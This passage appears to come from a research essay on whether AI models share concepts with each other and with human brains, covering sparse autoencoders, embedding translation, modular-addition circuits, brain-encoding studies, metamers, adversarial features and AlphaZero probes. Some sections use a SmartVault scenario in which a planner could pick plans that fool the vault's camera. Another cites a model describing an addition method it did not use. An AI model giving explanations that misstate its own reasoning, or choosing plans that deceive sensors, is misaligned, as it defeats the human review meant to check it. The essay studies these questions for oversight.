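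Untrained networks with random weights also had a higher CKA than trained ones, 0.864 against 0.612. Width probably inflates both figures, but it has little effect on neighbour agreement, which was also higher for the untrained networks, 0.592 against 0.435. A more likely explanation is that all these models read the same text, and even a random network preserves some of the differences between texts. Comparisons between vision and language models largely avoid this problem, because an image and its caption are different inputs. A score of 0.16 between a vision model and a language model is therefore better evidence of learned similarity than 0.6 between two language models.

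### What a teacher could do with shared neighbours

Suppose that a person and an AI system agreed about neighbours as much as vision and language models do. A teacher could then explain an unfamiliar case by comparing it with familiar ones, and the student would usually see why they belong together. Disagreements would also be useful. In the earlier example of an unidentified disease, the system would put certain patients close together although their records looked unrelated to the doctor, and those patients would be good material for a first lesson.

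Agreement about neighbours would help less with something entirely new. In the example with six living things, suppose the vision model places a seventh item at 12, between the salmon at 5 and the oak at 20. The language model puts the salmon at 21 and the oak at 4. Although the two models agree perfectly about the nearest neighbours of all six original items, someone who knew only the language model's layout couldn't tell where the seventh belongs. A teacher would need the models to agree about distances or directions, and the evidence for convergence is weakest for those.

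Neighbour scores are also averages, so two models can score high and still represent something as rare as the transistor trick differently. Most of these experiments used still images and text, whereas the SmartVault's predictor has to model the effects of the vault's actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among models of that kind as largely unexplored.

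Two systems can place the same items near each other without agreeing on what those items have in common. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. If a system enters the same state in response to horses and to cows on dark nights, that state might mean "horse" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might mean "horse or cow on a dark night" and never be mistaken. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of which things vary together can't decide between such readings, and suggests studying how a system uses its representations in tasks. In the SmartVault, a person and an AI system might both group a real diamond with an excellent fake, and score perfectly on a measure of shared neighbours, even though only one of them distinguishes being a diamond from looking like one. Likewise, a student who studies a list of the machine's neighbours may pick up "diamond"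 or "looks like a diamond", and her teacher can find out which only by testing her on a fake.

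## Do they share individual features and procedures?

A teacher conveys one concept at a time, so it isn't enough for two models to group the same things together. Rotating a model's activation space, for example, leaves every distance unchanged but changes what each activation means. Two models could therefore score perfectly on a measure of shared neighbours even if no activation in one meant the same as any activation in the other.

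Researchers first looked for shared concepts in single neurons. In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues found what they called Rosetta neurons in separately trained vision models. The blog post *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* describes these as neurons that responded to the same things in different models, such as curves, wheels or animal faces. But matching neurons one by one misses a lot, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and a network can spread one concept over many neurons.

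### Splitting activations into features

A **sparse autoencoder** is a small extra network that describes each representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. For activations h, a common version computes

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line gives every feature a strength, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second line multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts the parameters in both lines until the rebuilt activations ĥ are close to h. With made-up numbers, the activations for a photograph of a red wheel might be rebuilt as 3 times the wheel direction plus 1 times the red direction, with thousands of other features set to zero.

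Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so it could find a concept that researchers don't have. People or language models then look at the inputs that activate each feature and guess what it represents.

These are only candidate features, because training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the activations, even if the network doesn't use the same pieces. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

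### Two autoencoders on one network

If sparse autoencoders found a network's true features, two of them trained on the same network should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched features one-to-one between the two autoencoders to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its direction closely matched its counterpart's in both the encoder and the decoder. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% on the much larger Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret.

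In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison of 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features in a given autoencoder reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the newer study used a different model and a shorter list of features, and compared only the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose found that longer lists overlap less.

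Removing the stable features, which keep reappearing, harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details, such as a fragment of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or broad groups of meanings.

Even the unstable features occupied nearly the same region of activation space from one run to the next, but the autoencoders divided that region differently each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose true features they knew. Autoencoders reliably recovered 80 features that pointed in generally different directions, but 20 features that lay in a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This resembles Quine's example of the five oxen, in which two accounts divide the same phrase differently and both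 give a correct translation.

Too little training explains some of the disagreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched features from the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. But at 5 million tokens, reconstruction of the model's activations was already close to that of the larger run, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that someone else would find the same features. More data does not remove the problem entirely, as about 8% of features were still unstable when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens.

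A convincing description of a feature doesn't show that the feature will recur. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. A teacher should at least check that a feature recurs before building a lesson on it.

All of this disagreement arose within single networks, where the underlying features were the same. So if only a minority of features match between autoencoders trained separately on two different models, the models may still share many more.

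### One list of features for several models

One way around this problem is to train a single list of features for several models at once. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four models used the same numbered features. The shared list captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate autoencoders did.

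For the same piece of text, an average of 59 features were among the 128 strongest in all four models. A typical feature's strength in one model correlated at about 0.79 with its strength in another. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports similar overlap with a related method. Any two of its four models shared roughly 24 of their 32 active features, an overlap of about 0.6 when measured as shared features divided by all features in either set.

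The training rewards agreement between models, so their agreement may not show that they share features. Ognev and colleagues partly address this by freezing the list of features and then attaching models that had no part in creating it, including Hunyuan-1.8B, which Tencent released after the list was trained. Only the new model's encoder and decoder needed training, and the frozen list described the model's activations just as well as the model's own autoencoder did. Some of the agreement is still built in, because the new encoder is trained to select the same features as the original models. But the encoder is only a linear map with a cut-off, so it can do little more than read out what the new model already encodes.

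Like a linear probe, this shows that information is present but not how the model uses it. Ognev and colleagues found less similarity between models in how they use features. Scores for how a feature relates to the incoming text and to the model's output had correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48 between models. But strengthening the same feature pushed all the models towards the same concept, though the side effects on their fluency differed somewhat.

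Automatic labelling gave a clear description to only about 17% of the shared features. Those descriptions transferred well between models. The remaining features could include anything from hard-to-name concepts to arbitrary fragments. Because all these models learned from human text, their shared features give little evidence about concepts that no human has had.

### Translation without a dictionary

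Quine's linguist could at least see the rabbit that the speaker saw. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between two models without a single example that both had processed. They used text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one list of numbers. They took embeddings of a million passages from one model and of a million different passages from the other, then trained a translator called vec2vec to meet several conditions:

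- A second network, trained to spot translations, can't tell them from the other model's real embeddings.
- Translating an embedding into the other space and back returns the original.
- Passages that were close together before translation are still close together afterwards.

To test the translator, Jha and colleagues gave it the first model's embedding of a new passage. They then checked whether, out of 8,192 candidates, the result was closest to the second model's embedding of the same passage. A random guess would be right about 0.01% of the time. For models built on different base networks, the translator was right 82–100% of the time. Dropping the second or the third condition cut its accuracy from 91% to nearly zero on the pair they tested.

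The translation can also be very simple. In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) groups each model's embeddings into clusters, then matches clusters across models by comparing how similar each model's clusters are to one another. He then fits a linear map, close to a rotation, and refines it. He reports that this performs as well as vec2vec or better, using 60,000 passages instead of two million. It is also much more stable than vec2vec, which Jha and colleagues had to run several times, keeping the best attempt.

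This is good evidence that the models share more than broad categories, because the method could not have found the right translation if many different ones had fitted equally well. But both sets of passages came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, so both contained the common topics that anchor the translation.

On medical records, accuracy for models with different bases fell to between 1% and 60%. Jha and colleagues also tried to identify patients' diseases from the translated embeddings of the records, making ten guesses per record. At least one guess was right for 9–36% of the records, compared with 76–100% with the original embeddings. A translator that works on everyday topics can therefore lose much of the important information in a specialised one. Translation to and from CLIP, which was trained partly on images, ranged from complete failure to 72% accuracy.

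### The clock and the pizza

Two networks with the same features may compute with them differently. The best-studied case is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on the same task with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks placed the numbers around circles but computed sums from those circles in different ways.

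On an ordinary clock face, each hour is 30° from the next, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The **clock** procedure adds the angles to get 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

The **pizza** procedure takes the midpoint of the straight line between 10 and 3, which is near the centre of the face, in the direction of 15°. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. For example, the midpoint between 6 and 7 is on the opposite side, at 195°. The network identifies which line the midpoint is on and reads off the answer, like checking which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

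To add a and b, each procedure gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest:

clock score = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

For 10 + 3, the clock gives the correct answer, 1, a score of 1 and its neighbour, 2, a score of 0.87. The pizza gives them 0.26 and 0.22, so it still picks the right answer, but by a smaller margin because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite each other. For 1 + 7, the numbers are exactly opposite, so the point halfway between them is the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. The networks compensate by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order around each. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4% when they left it three.

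A small change in design was enough to change which procedure networks learned. The clock procedure has to multiply its inputs, which is easy with a language model's standard attention mechanism. Networks with a simplified attention mechanism tended to learn the pizza procedure instead, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure in parallel.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles finding a number below 12 from two remainders. If the number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, it is 1, 4, 7 or 10. If it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, it is 2, 6 or 10. Only 10 fits both. In the networks, each circle narrows down the answer approximately,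 and the circles together identify it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise argues that the shapes inside the pizza networks are flattened versions of a shape found in the others, though its analysis covers only modular addition.

These replies make the divergence look much smaller, and someone teaching the general idea could use the abstract algorithm for both networks. But the two procedures still have different weak points, so anyone predicting when a network will make a mistake needs to know which procedure it uses.

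### Adding one way and explaining another

A model can also describe a procedure that it doesn't use. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum, and another finds its exact last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gives 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It need not have been lying. It could have learned the explanation from people who wrote about arithmetic, and developed its own procedure because training rewarded it for predicting the right digits. Nothing in that training required the two to match. This is one sum in a small model from 2024, so it doesn't show how often explanations and procedures differ,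 but it does show that a model can fluently explain a correct method that isn't the one it used.

The mismatch does no harm to a student learning arithmetic, because the school method always works and is much easier for a person than Claude's. But suppose a model is far better than any toxicologist at predicting which new drugs will damage the liver, and somebody asks it to teach its method. If the model draws its explanation from textbooks, the student will learn what toxicologists already know. She will do well on familiar compounds but go wrong on those that the model predicts better than toxicologists do.

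Researchers could find this out by testing her on new compounds without the model's help. If she did as well as the model, it wouldn't matter much whether the model used the same method. If she did no better than other toxicologists, researchers could look inside the model for whatever the explanation had left out, as Anthropic did for addition. But they would be relying on features that may have no names and may not appear in a second autoencoder.

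### What a plan reviewer needs

The person in front of the SmartVault needs the concepts the plan depends on. To judge the transistor attack, she has to recognise the physical effect it exploits and know what that effect does to the computer's memory. The effect and its consequences are facts about the world, so she can check them by experiment. A feature she shares with the AI system would help her recognise the effect, but two models can have the same feature and use it differently, so she still has to learn what follows from the effect.

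A reviewer doesn't need to reason as the system does. If she can work out a plan's effects by her own method, she can check the plan without knowing how the system produced it, just as an accountant can check a total without knowing how the software added it up. The evidence that models share features therefore matters more to her than the evidence that their procedures differ.

But if she can't work out the effects herself and has to rely on the system's prediction, she needs to know where its procedure fails. A predictor with a weakness like the pizza's could be right in nearly every case that people check and wrong in a few that look no different to them. A search for the plan with the best predicted result would tend to pick one of those few, just as it would tend to pick a plan that fools the SmartVault's camera.

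## Do AI representations match those of human brains and minds?

Two AI systems can share a feature that no person has, so convergence among AI systems helps people learn AI concepts only if human representations converge with them too. Researchers test this by showing the same pictures or sentences to models and to people. Huh and colleagues expect human and AI representations to match because brains and machines both have to extract the structure behind images, text and sounds. Their other reason is that evolution shaped human vision for some of the tasks that engineers train networks to do, such as classifying whole images.

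### Comparing a network with a brain

Most of the brain data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in cubes of brain called voxels. Each voxel is a couple of millimetres wide and contains a huge number of neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. It times brain activity much more precisely than fMRI but locates it less precisely. Electrodes record neurons directly, usually in monkeys.

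The commonest comparison is an **encoding model**, a regression that predicts the recordings from a network's activations. For each voxel, researchers take the network's activations h_i for many images and fit weights w that reproduce the voxel's responses y_i:

choose w to minimise Σ (y_i − w·h_i)² + λ|w|²

The second term penalises large weights so that the regression doesn't overfit to noise. The researchers then predict the voxel's responses to images they left out of the fitting. The score R is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, and noise in the recordings keeps it below 1 even for a perfect model.

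Representational similarity analysis can also compare a network with a brain, and it needs no fitted weights. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) points out that both methods disregard what individual neurons are tuned to.

How well a network and a brain appear to match depends on which one is used to predict the other. Suppose a brain region responds only to whether a picture contains something alive, and a network has a thousand independent dimensions, one of which encodes the same thing. Predicting the brain region from the network gives a perfect score, because the regression can give the other 999 dimensions zero weight. Predicting the network from the brain region succeeds for only one dimension in a thousand. Most published brain scores come from predicting the brain, so they test whether the machine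 has what people have. They don't test whether people have the network's other dimensions, which matters to someone who has to learn from the machine.

### Size, training and data

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabeled images, varying the model's size, the length of training and the kind of training images. They compared the models with fMRI recordings from eight people, who each looked at about 10,000 photographs, and MEG recordings from four others.

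Training raised the average score across voxels from 0.03 to 0.09, though that average includes many voxels that have little to do with vision. In the best voxel, R was 0.45, so the model predicted about 20% of the variation in its responses. Model size made less difference than training. The largest of the four models in the size comparison had about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest but scored 0.107 against 0.096, with most of the gain in higher regions of the cortex.

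The model's order of processing matched the brain's much better than one would expect from the average score. The model's early layers best predicted the earliest MEG responses, and its late layers best predicted the latest, with a correlation of 0.96.

To test the effect of the training data, Raugel and colleagues trained three otherwise identical models on ten million images each, using a different kind of image for each model: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the model trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best in most regions, including V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

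This result partly supports both sides of the argument about shared training data. A network trained only on images of cells still learns something that helps predict how a brain responds to a street scene, which people's habits as photographers can't explain. But the match is closer when the network is trained on images of what people see, so a superhuman system trained on genomes or telescope data would probably resemble human brains less. The brain regions furthest from V1 also took the most training to match, which suggests that simple visual features are the easiest to share.

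### Language models and flexible regression

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023, 22 of which used encoding models. Larger and more capable language models generally predicted brain activity better. Antonello and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in model size raised the prediction score by about the same amount. Models trained on pictures or video as well as text tended to do better than those trained on text alone, particularly in brain regions that process meaning.

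Two of the reviewed studies make scale look less important. In one, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a growing child, came close to the highest score, and models trained on billions of words did little better. Much of the resemblance therefore appears long before a model can do anything that people find difficult.

In the other study, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. After they subtracted what the untrained models could predict, larger models no longer did better, and training may even have contributed less in larger models. López-Cardona and colleagues still think the evidence as a whole supports an effect of size, which seems generous given the results of controlling for width.

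An untrained network can predict brain activity because each of its activations is an arbitrary mixture of its inputs, and a regression can combine thousands of these mixtures to approximate brightness, edges or word length fairly well. In the DINOv3 study, the untrained model scored 0.03, a third of the trained model's score. Testing on held-out images prevents memorised noise from counting as a match, but it doesn't prevent matches based on these simple features.

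Gröger and colleagues warn that regressions with many dimensions can inflate brain scores and may fail to identify the models that are brain-like. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, add that models with very different designs now predict neural data about equally well, especially when the mapping has many free weights. If almost any large network can predict neural data well, then doing so is weak evidence about which concepts a network has.

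### The dimensions that brains and networks share

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, ran the regression in the direction that matters to a learner. They took more than 200,000 dimensions from vision networks that differed in their starting weights, their design or their task. Each dimension was a principal component, one of the independent directions along which a layer's activations vary. Using 872 photographs that eight people had seen in a scanner, they gave every dimension two scores:

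universality = median correlation when other networks predict it

brain similarity = mean correlation when a person's fMRI responses predict it

Most dimensions scored close to zero on both scores. A small number scored high on both, and almost none were shared with the brain but missing from other networks. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.61 to 0.68 for the three sets of trained networks. It fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 after Chen and Bonner accounted for shared dimensions tending to be those with the most variation in activations. The trend also held when they matched dimensions one to one without any regression, so flexible fitting doesn't explain it.

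A post on the forum LessWrong, *universal dimensions of visual representation*, called this "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The finding is good evidence that the features networks share with each other are also the ones they share with people. Among late-layer dimensions, the hundred most universal grouped pictures by meaning, with clusters for people, animals, food and sports, while the hundred least universal did not. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) similarly found that, across 162 models, the more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted activity in monkeys' visual cortex better than the other half did.

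The shared part may be small, though. When Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most universal dimensions of each trained network, its similarity to the brain stayed about the same or rose slightly. Five dimensions can separate animals from food and people from landscapes, but they can't distinguish thousands of concepts. A network could therefore get its usual similarity score even if it shared only those few dimensions with people. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* gives an example from one part of the visual cortex, where pictures containing animate things seemed to account for a disproportionate share of the match.

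The remaining dimensions are not necessarily alien. Many carry very little of a network's activity, and some may be left over from its random starting weights. A brain could also encode the same property as one of these dimensions, but in neurons scattered too finely for fMRI to detect.

Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, chose some sentences on which several language models' representations agreed closely and others on which they agreed poorly. The models predicted people's brain responses better for the first group, and vision models showed the same pattern with images. This would be expected if models agree where they share representations with brains. But the sentences on which models agree might also just be easier to represent, in which case any reasonable model would predict the responses to them.

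*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) is harder to reconcile with a common core. It scored images by how consistently different people's brains represented them, and separately by how consistently artificial networks did. The two sets of scores had little correlation, even for the late visual regions that help people to recognise objects. The studies differ in their materials and research questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But a teacher couldn't assume that people will all see a case the same way just because every AI system agrees on it.

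### Better at the task, worse at predicting the brain

The most accurate vision models used to predict primate brains best, as we would expect if capability led to human-like concepts, but *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes how that trend reversed. The paper examines predictions of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of primate vision that is important for recognising objects. On a public benchmark called Brain-Score, these predictions improved until models classified about 70% of ImageNet's photographs correctly and explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but more accurate models did worse. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) had reported the reversal two years earlier.

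Linsley and colleagues then tested hundreds of models from a standard library on a version of ImageNet for which human scores exist. Of these, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. EVA-02, one of those four, came out in 2023 but predicted the neurons no better than a model from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues had people mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object, then compared these marks with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best match came from a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its images. Its maps captured about half of the variation in people's marks. The match dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which relied more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks.

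A watermark is a familiar concept, and anyone who sees the map can quickly understand that the network detects watermarks and could use the same cue themselves. Some of the extra accuracy may also reflect knowledge of ImageNet's particular labels and photographers more than knowledge of the world. The reversal is therefore strong evidence that better performance doesn't automatically bring human-like features, but much weaker evidence that people couldn't learn the features that replace them.

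The reversal seems to conflict with the DINOv3 study, in which larger models were more brain-like. Raugel and colleagues compared different-sized models from one family, all trained without labels, with fMRI from people. Linsley and colleagues compared models from many families, all trained on ImageNet's labels, with recordings of single neurons in monkeys. Training on labels may make the most accurate models less brain-like, but neither study tested this. Linsley and colleagues found no feature of design or training that explained why some of the more accurate models predicted the neurons better than others.

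### Pictures that only the machine recognises

High brain scores can coexist with strange behaviour. Feather and colleagues demonstrated this with model **metamers**, inputs that are physically different but produce nearly the same activations in a model. The word comes from the study of colour, where two different mixtures of light can look identical to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

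1. Show the network a photograph, say of a bird, and record its activations at one stage.
2. Start again from random noise, and repeatedly adjust the pixels to bring the activations at that stage closer to the recorded ones.
3. Stop when the two sets of activations are almost identical and the network also classifies the new image as a bird.
4. Ask people which of 16 categories the new image belongs to.

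A metamer is an image made to produce nearly the same activity as a natural image at one stage of a network. If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore, such as lighting or position, people would recognise the object in the metamer. People usually recognised metamers made from early stages, but for the latest stages their answers were close to guessing, and many of the images looked like static. This happened with all ten standard vision models that Feather and colleagues tested, including three that had placed first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting neurons' responses. Two models of hearing gave the same result with spoken words. Changes to a model's design or training made its metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less often than the model did.

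Ordinary tests would miss this, because a network can classify real photographs correctly and still respond to an enormous number of meaningless images as if they were those photographs. Its concept is then something like "a bird, or this particular kind of static", which is a stranger version of "a horse, or a cow on a dark night". The flaw may do little harm until something searches for inputs that score well, as the SmartVault's planner does.

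Other networks mostly couldn't recognise these images either. The metamers that people found hardest were also hardest for other models, which suggests that each network had its own blind spots. This is reassuring for believers in natural abstraction, and it fits what Bosch and colleagues call the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which successful representations are alike and failures differ. If this held generally, a teacher could discard whatever one network doesn't share with the others and keep a core that people share too, but adversarial images show why this filter isn't safe.

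### Features that machines share and people barely use

An adversarial image is one altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. For example, an altered photograph of a dog still looks like the same dog to a person, but the network labels it a cat. An image designed to fool one network often fools another. Researchers first treated these failures as quirks of individual networks, which left this overlap unexplained.

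Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks are picking up real patterns in the photographs. Take two classes, with label y = +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the strength of some feature in image x. The feature is useful if it points towards the right label on average:

average of y·f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if this stays true when an adversary may add any small change δ to each image:

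average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) > 0

A **non-robust feature** meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel is brighter by 0.02 units in pictures of cats and darker by 0.02 in pictures of dogs, on top of independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Nobody could see a difference fifty times smaller than the noise. But if a network adds up all the pixels and divides by 100, the result averages +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, still with a standard deviation of 1, so the network is right about 98% of the time. An adversary who shifts every pixel by 0.04 in the wrong direction makes it wrong about 98% of the time.

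Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether real networks use features of this kind. They altered each training photograph until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, many of the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" for an obvious dog. A new network trained on these photographs and labels still classified 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

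In a stricter version, they gave each class its own fixed wrong label, so that anything a person could see in the training photographs pointed to a wrong answer. The new network still got 44% right. It can only have learned from the tiny alterations, so these must contain something that also occurs in unaltered photographs and helps to identify them. Network designs that learned more from the altered photographs were also easier to fool with adversarial images made for another network.

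Such features only partly fit the natural abstraction hypothesis and Yudkowsky's view. Different networks learn them and they are predictive, as the hypothesis would lead one to expect, but people hardly use them, as Yudkowsky would expect. They also count against the Anna Karenina scenario, because here the networks share something that people lack. Bosch and colleagues' account explains them better. They argue that systems share representations where their data, goals and other constraints overlap, so classifiers trained on the same kind of photographs may well share features with each other that they don't share with people.

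Later work narrowed the claim. In a 2019 reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that fool one network but don't transfer to others or teach a new network anything useful. Some adversarial images therefore exploit the quirks of one network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that non-robust features that help a classifier are far less useful to networks that learn without labels. If that holds up, these features are specific to one way of learning from photographs, so they are poor candidates for summaries that every capable learner will find.

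Researchers also disagree about whether people are really unable to see what networks respond to in adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people odd patterns that networks confidently classify as ordinary objects. When asked to guess which of two labels the machine had chosen, people were right about three-quarters of the time. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that this result depended heavily on the images and on the wrong label offered as the alternative. With harder alternatives, agreement fell to near chance. Many of the patterns also had visible hints, such as the stitching of a baseball, which the faint alterations to a dog photograph don't have.

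In a more direct test, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*) showed people two versions of a photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 256. So human vision is somewhat sensitive to these features, but far less than a network is.

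A person can learn a feature without being able to see it. In the made-up example, she could use a computer to add up the brightness of the pixels and sort cats from dogs as well as the network does, much as astronomers use spectra to identify elements they can't see. This works because the rule is short. If the pattern assigned an arbitrary sign to each of the 10,000 pixels, she would need the whole list of signs and would learn very little by using it. For teaching, whether a feature has a short description matters more than whether people can see it, and it is mostly unknown whether real non-robust features have short descriptions.

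### Moving models and people closer together

Some of the mismatch is easy to reduce. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started with millions of human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. A model's answer is the object left over after pairing the two whose representations are closest. The researchers fitted a simple adjustment to one strong vision model so that its answers agreed with people's. They then used the adjusted model to produce similar judgements for a much larger set of images, and trained other vision models to reproduce those judgements.

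The retrained models matched new human judgements better than before at every level, from broad differences, such as between an animal and a vehicle, to fine differences within a category. The gain was largest for broad differences. The retrained models also learned new categories better from a few examples and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of image.

By default, capable vision models don't arrange the world quite as people do, even at the level of broad categories. But a fairly simple adjustment brought their arrangement much closer to the human one, so the models must already have contained most of the necessary information, with different weights. Linsley and colleagues likewise found that training networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do made them better at predicting how neurons respond. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*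 examined nine models retrained on human similarity judgements and found that eight had more universal dimensions than before. That fits the idea that people and networks partly summarise the same world.

Retraining of this kind is more useful for concepts people already have than for concepts only the machine has. A tutor whose sense of similarity matches the student's will probably choose better examples. But people looking at photographs would judge a real diamond and an excellent fake to be almost identical. Training a model to agree with them would encourage it to downplay whatever distinguishes the two, which might be what the person in front of the SmartVault needs to learn.

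The other way to reduce the mismatch is to train people. Bosch and colleagues point out that people represent familiar faces and objects differently from unfamiliar ones, and that learning to read, or playing a lot of Pokémon as a child, may produce brain regions that specialise in words or Pokémon. They use this as evidence against universal representations, but it also means that people's representations can change. Training presumably makes a radiologist's brain a closer match to a network that reads scans. The participants in these brain studies looked, read or listened without being taught the features the networks used, so the scores measure the match before any such teaching.

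## Do concepts stay human-like once a system outperforms people?

As vision models became more accurate, they got better at predicting the responses of primate neurons up to a certain accuracy, then got worse. If concepts in general follow that pattern, premise 3 looks much less certain. The premise is that the extra concepts of a superhuman system are compact summaries of the world, but it doesn't specify how those concepts relate to the ones people already have.

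A system that outperforms people might do so by refining human concepts. A chess player who becomes much stronger still thinks about the safety of her king, but she judges it more accurately and knows more exceptions. In that case, we should find human concepts inside a system however strong it becomes. But human concepts suit a learner who calculates slowly and forgets most of what she sees, and a system without those limits might replace them with something better. Human concepts would then become easier to detect as a system approaches human level, and harder to detect as it surpasses it.

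Replacing human concepts with new ones wouldn't by itself refute premise 3, because the new concepts could also be compact, as curved spacetime is. But it would make teaching harder, because a teacher could no longer start from what the student knows.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so it can't have picked up human concepts from its data. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues ran positions from human games through its network and trained linear probes on each of the 20 layers (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). Some probes had to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. Others had to predict the score that Stockfish 8, a chess engine with human-written evaluation rules, gives to a feature such as mobility or king safety. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on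 the raw board and on random targets.

Many concepts were easier to read from the network's activations than from the board. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe on the tenth layer explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. That is a close match, but with 25% unexplained, the typical error is still about half the normal spread of scores (√0.25 = 0.5).

The value of the pieces began to influence AlphaZero's assessments first, at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000, when many other concepts also became easier to detect. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those that people teach beginners. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, reached similar conclusions from games between successive versions before he saw the measurements. He thought that the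 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step one mainly because it valued the pieces more accurately, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety.

A second training run developed the concepts in much the same way. This is better evidence for premise 2 than anything from language models.

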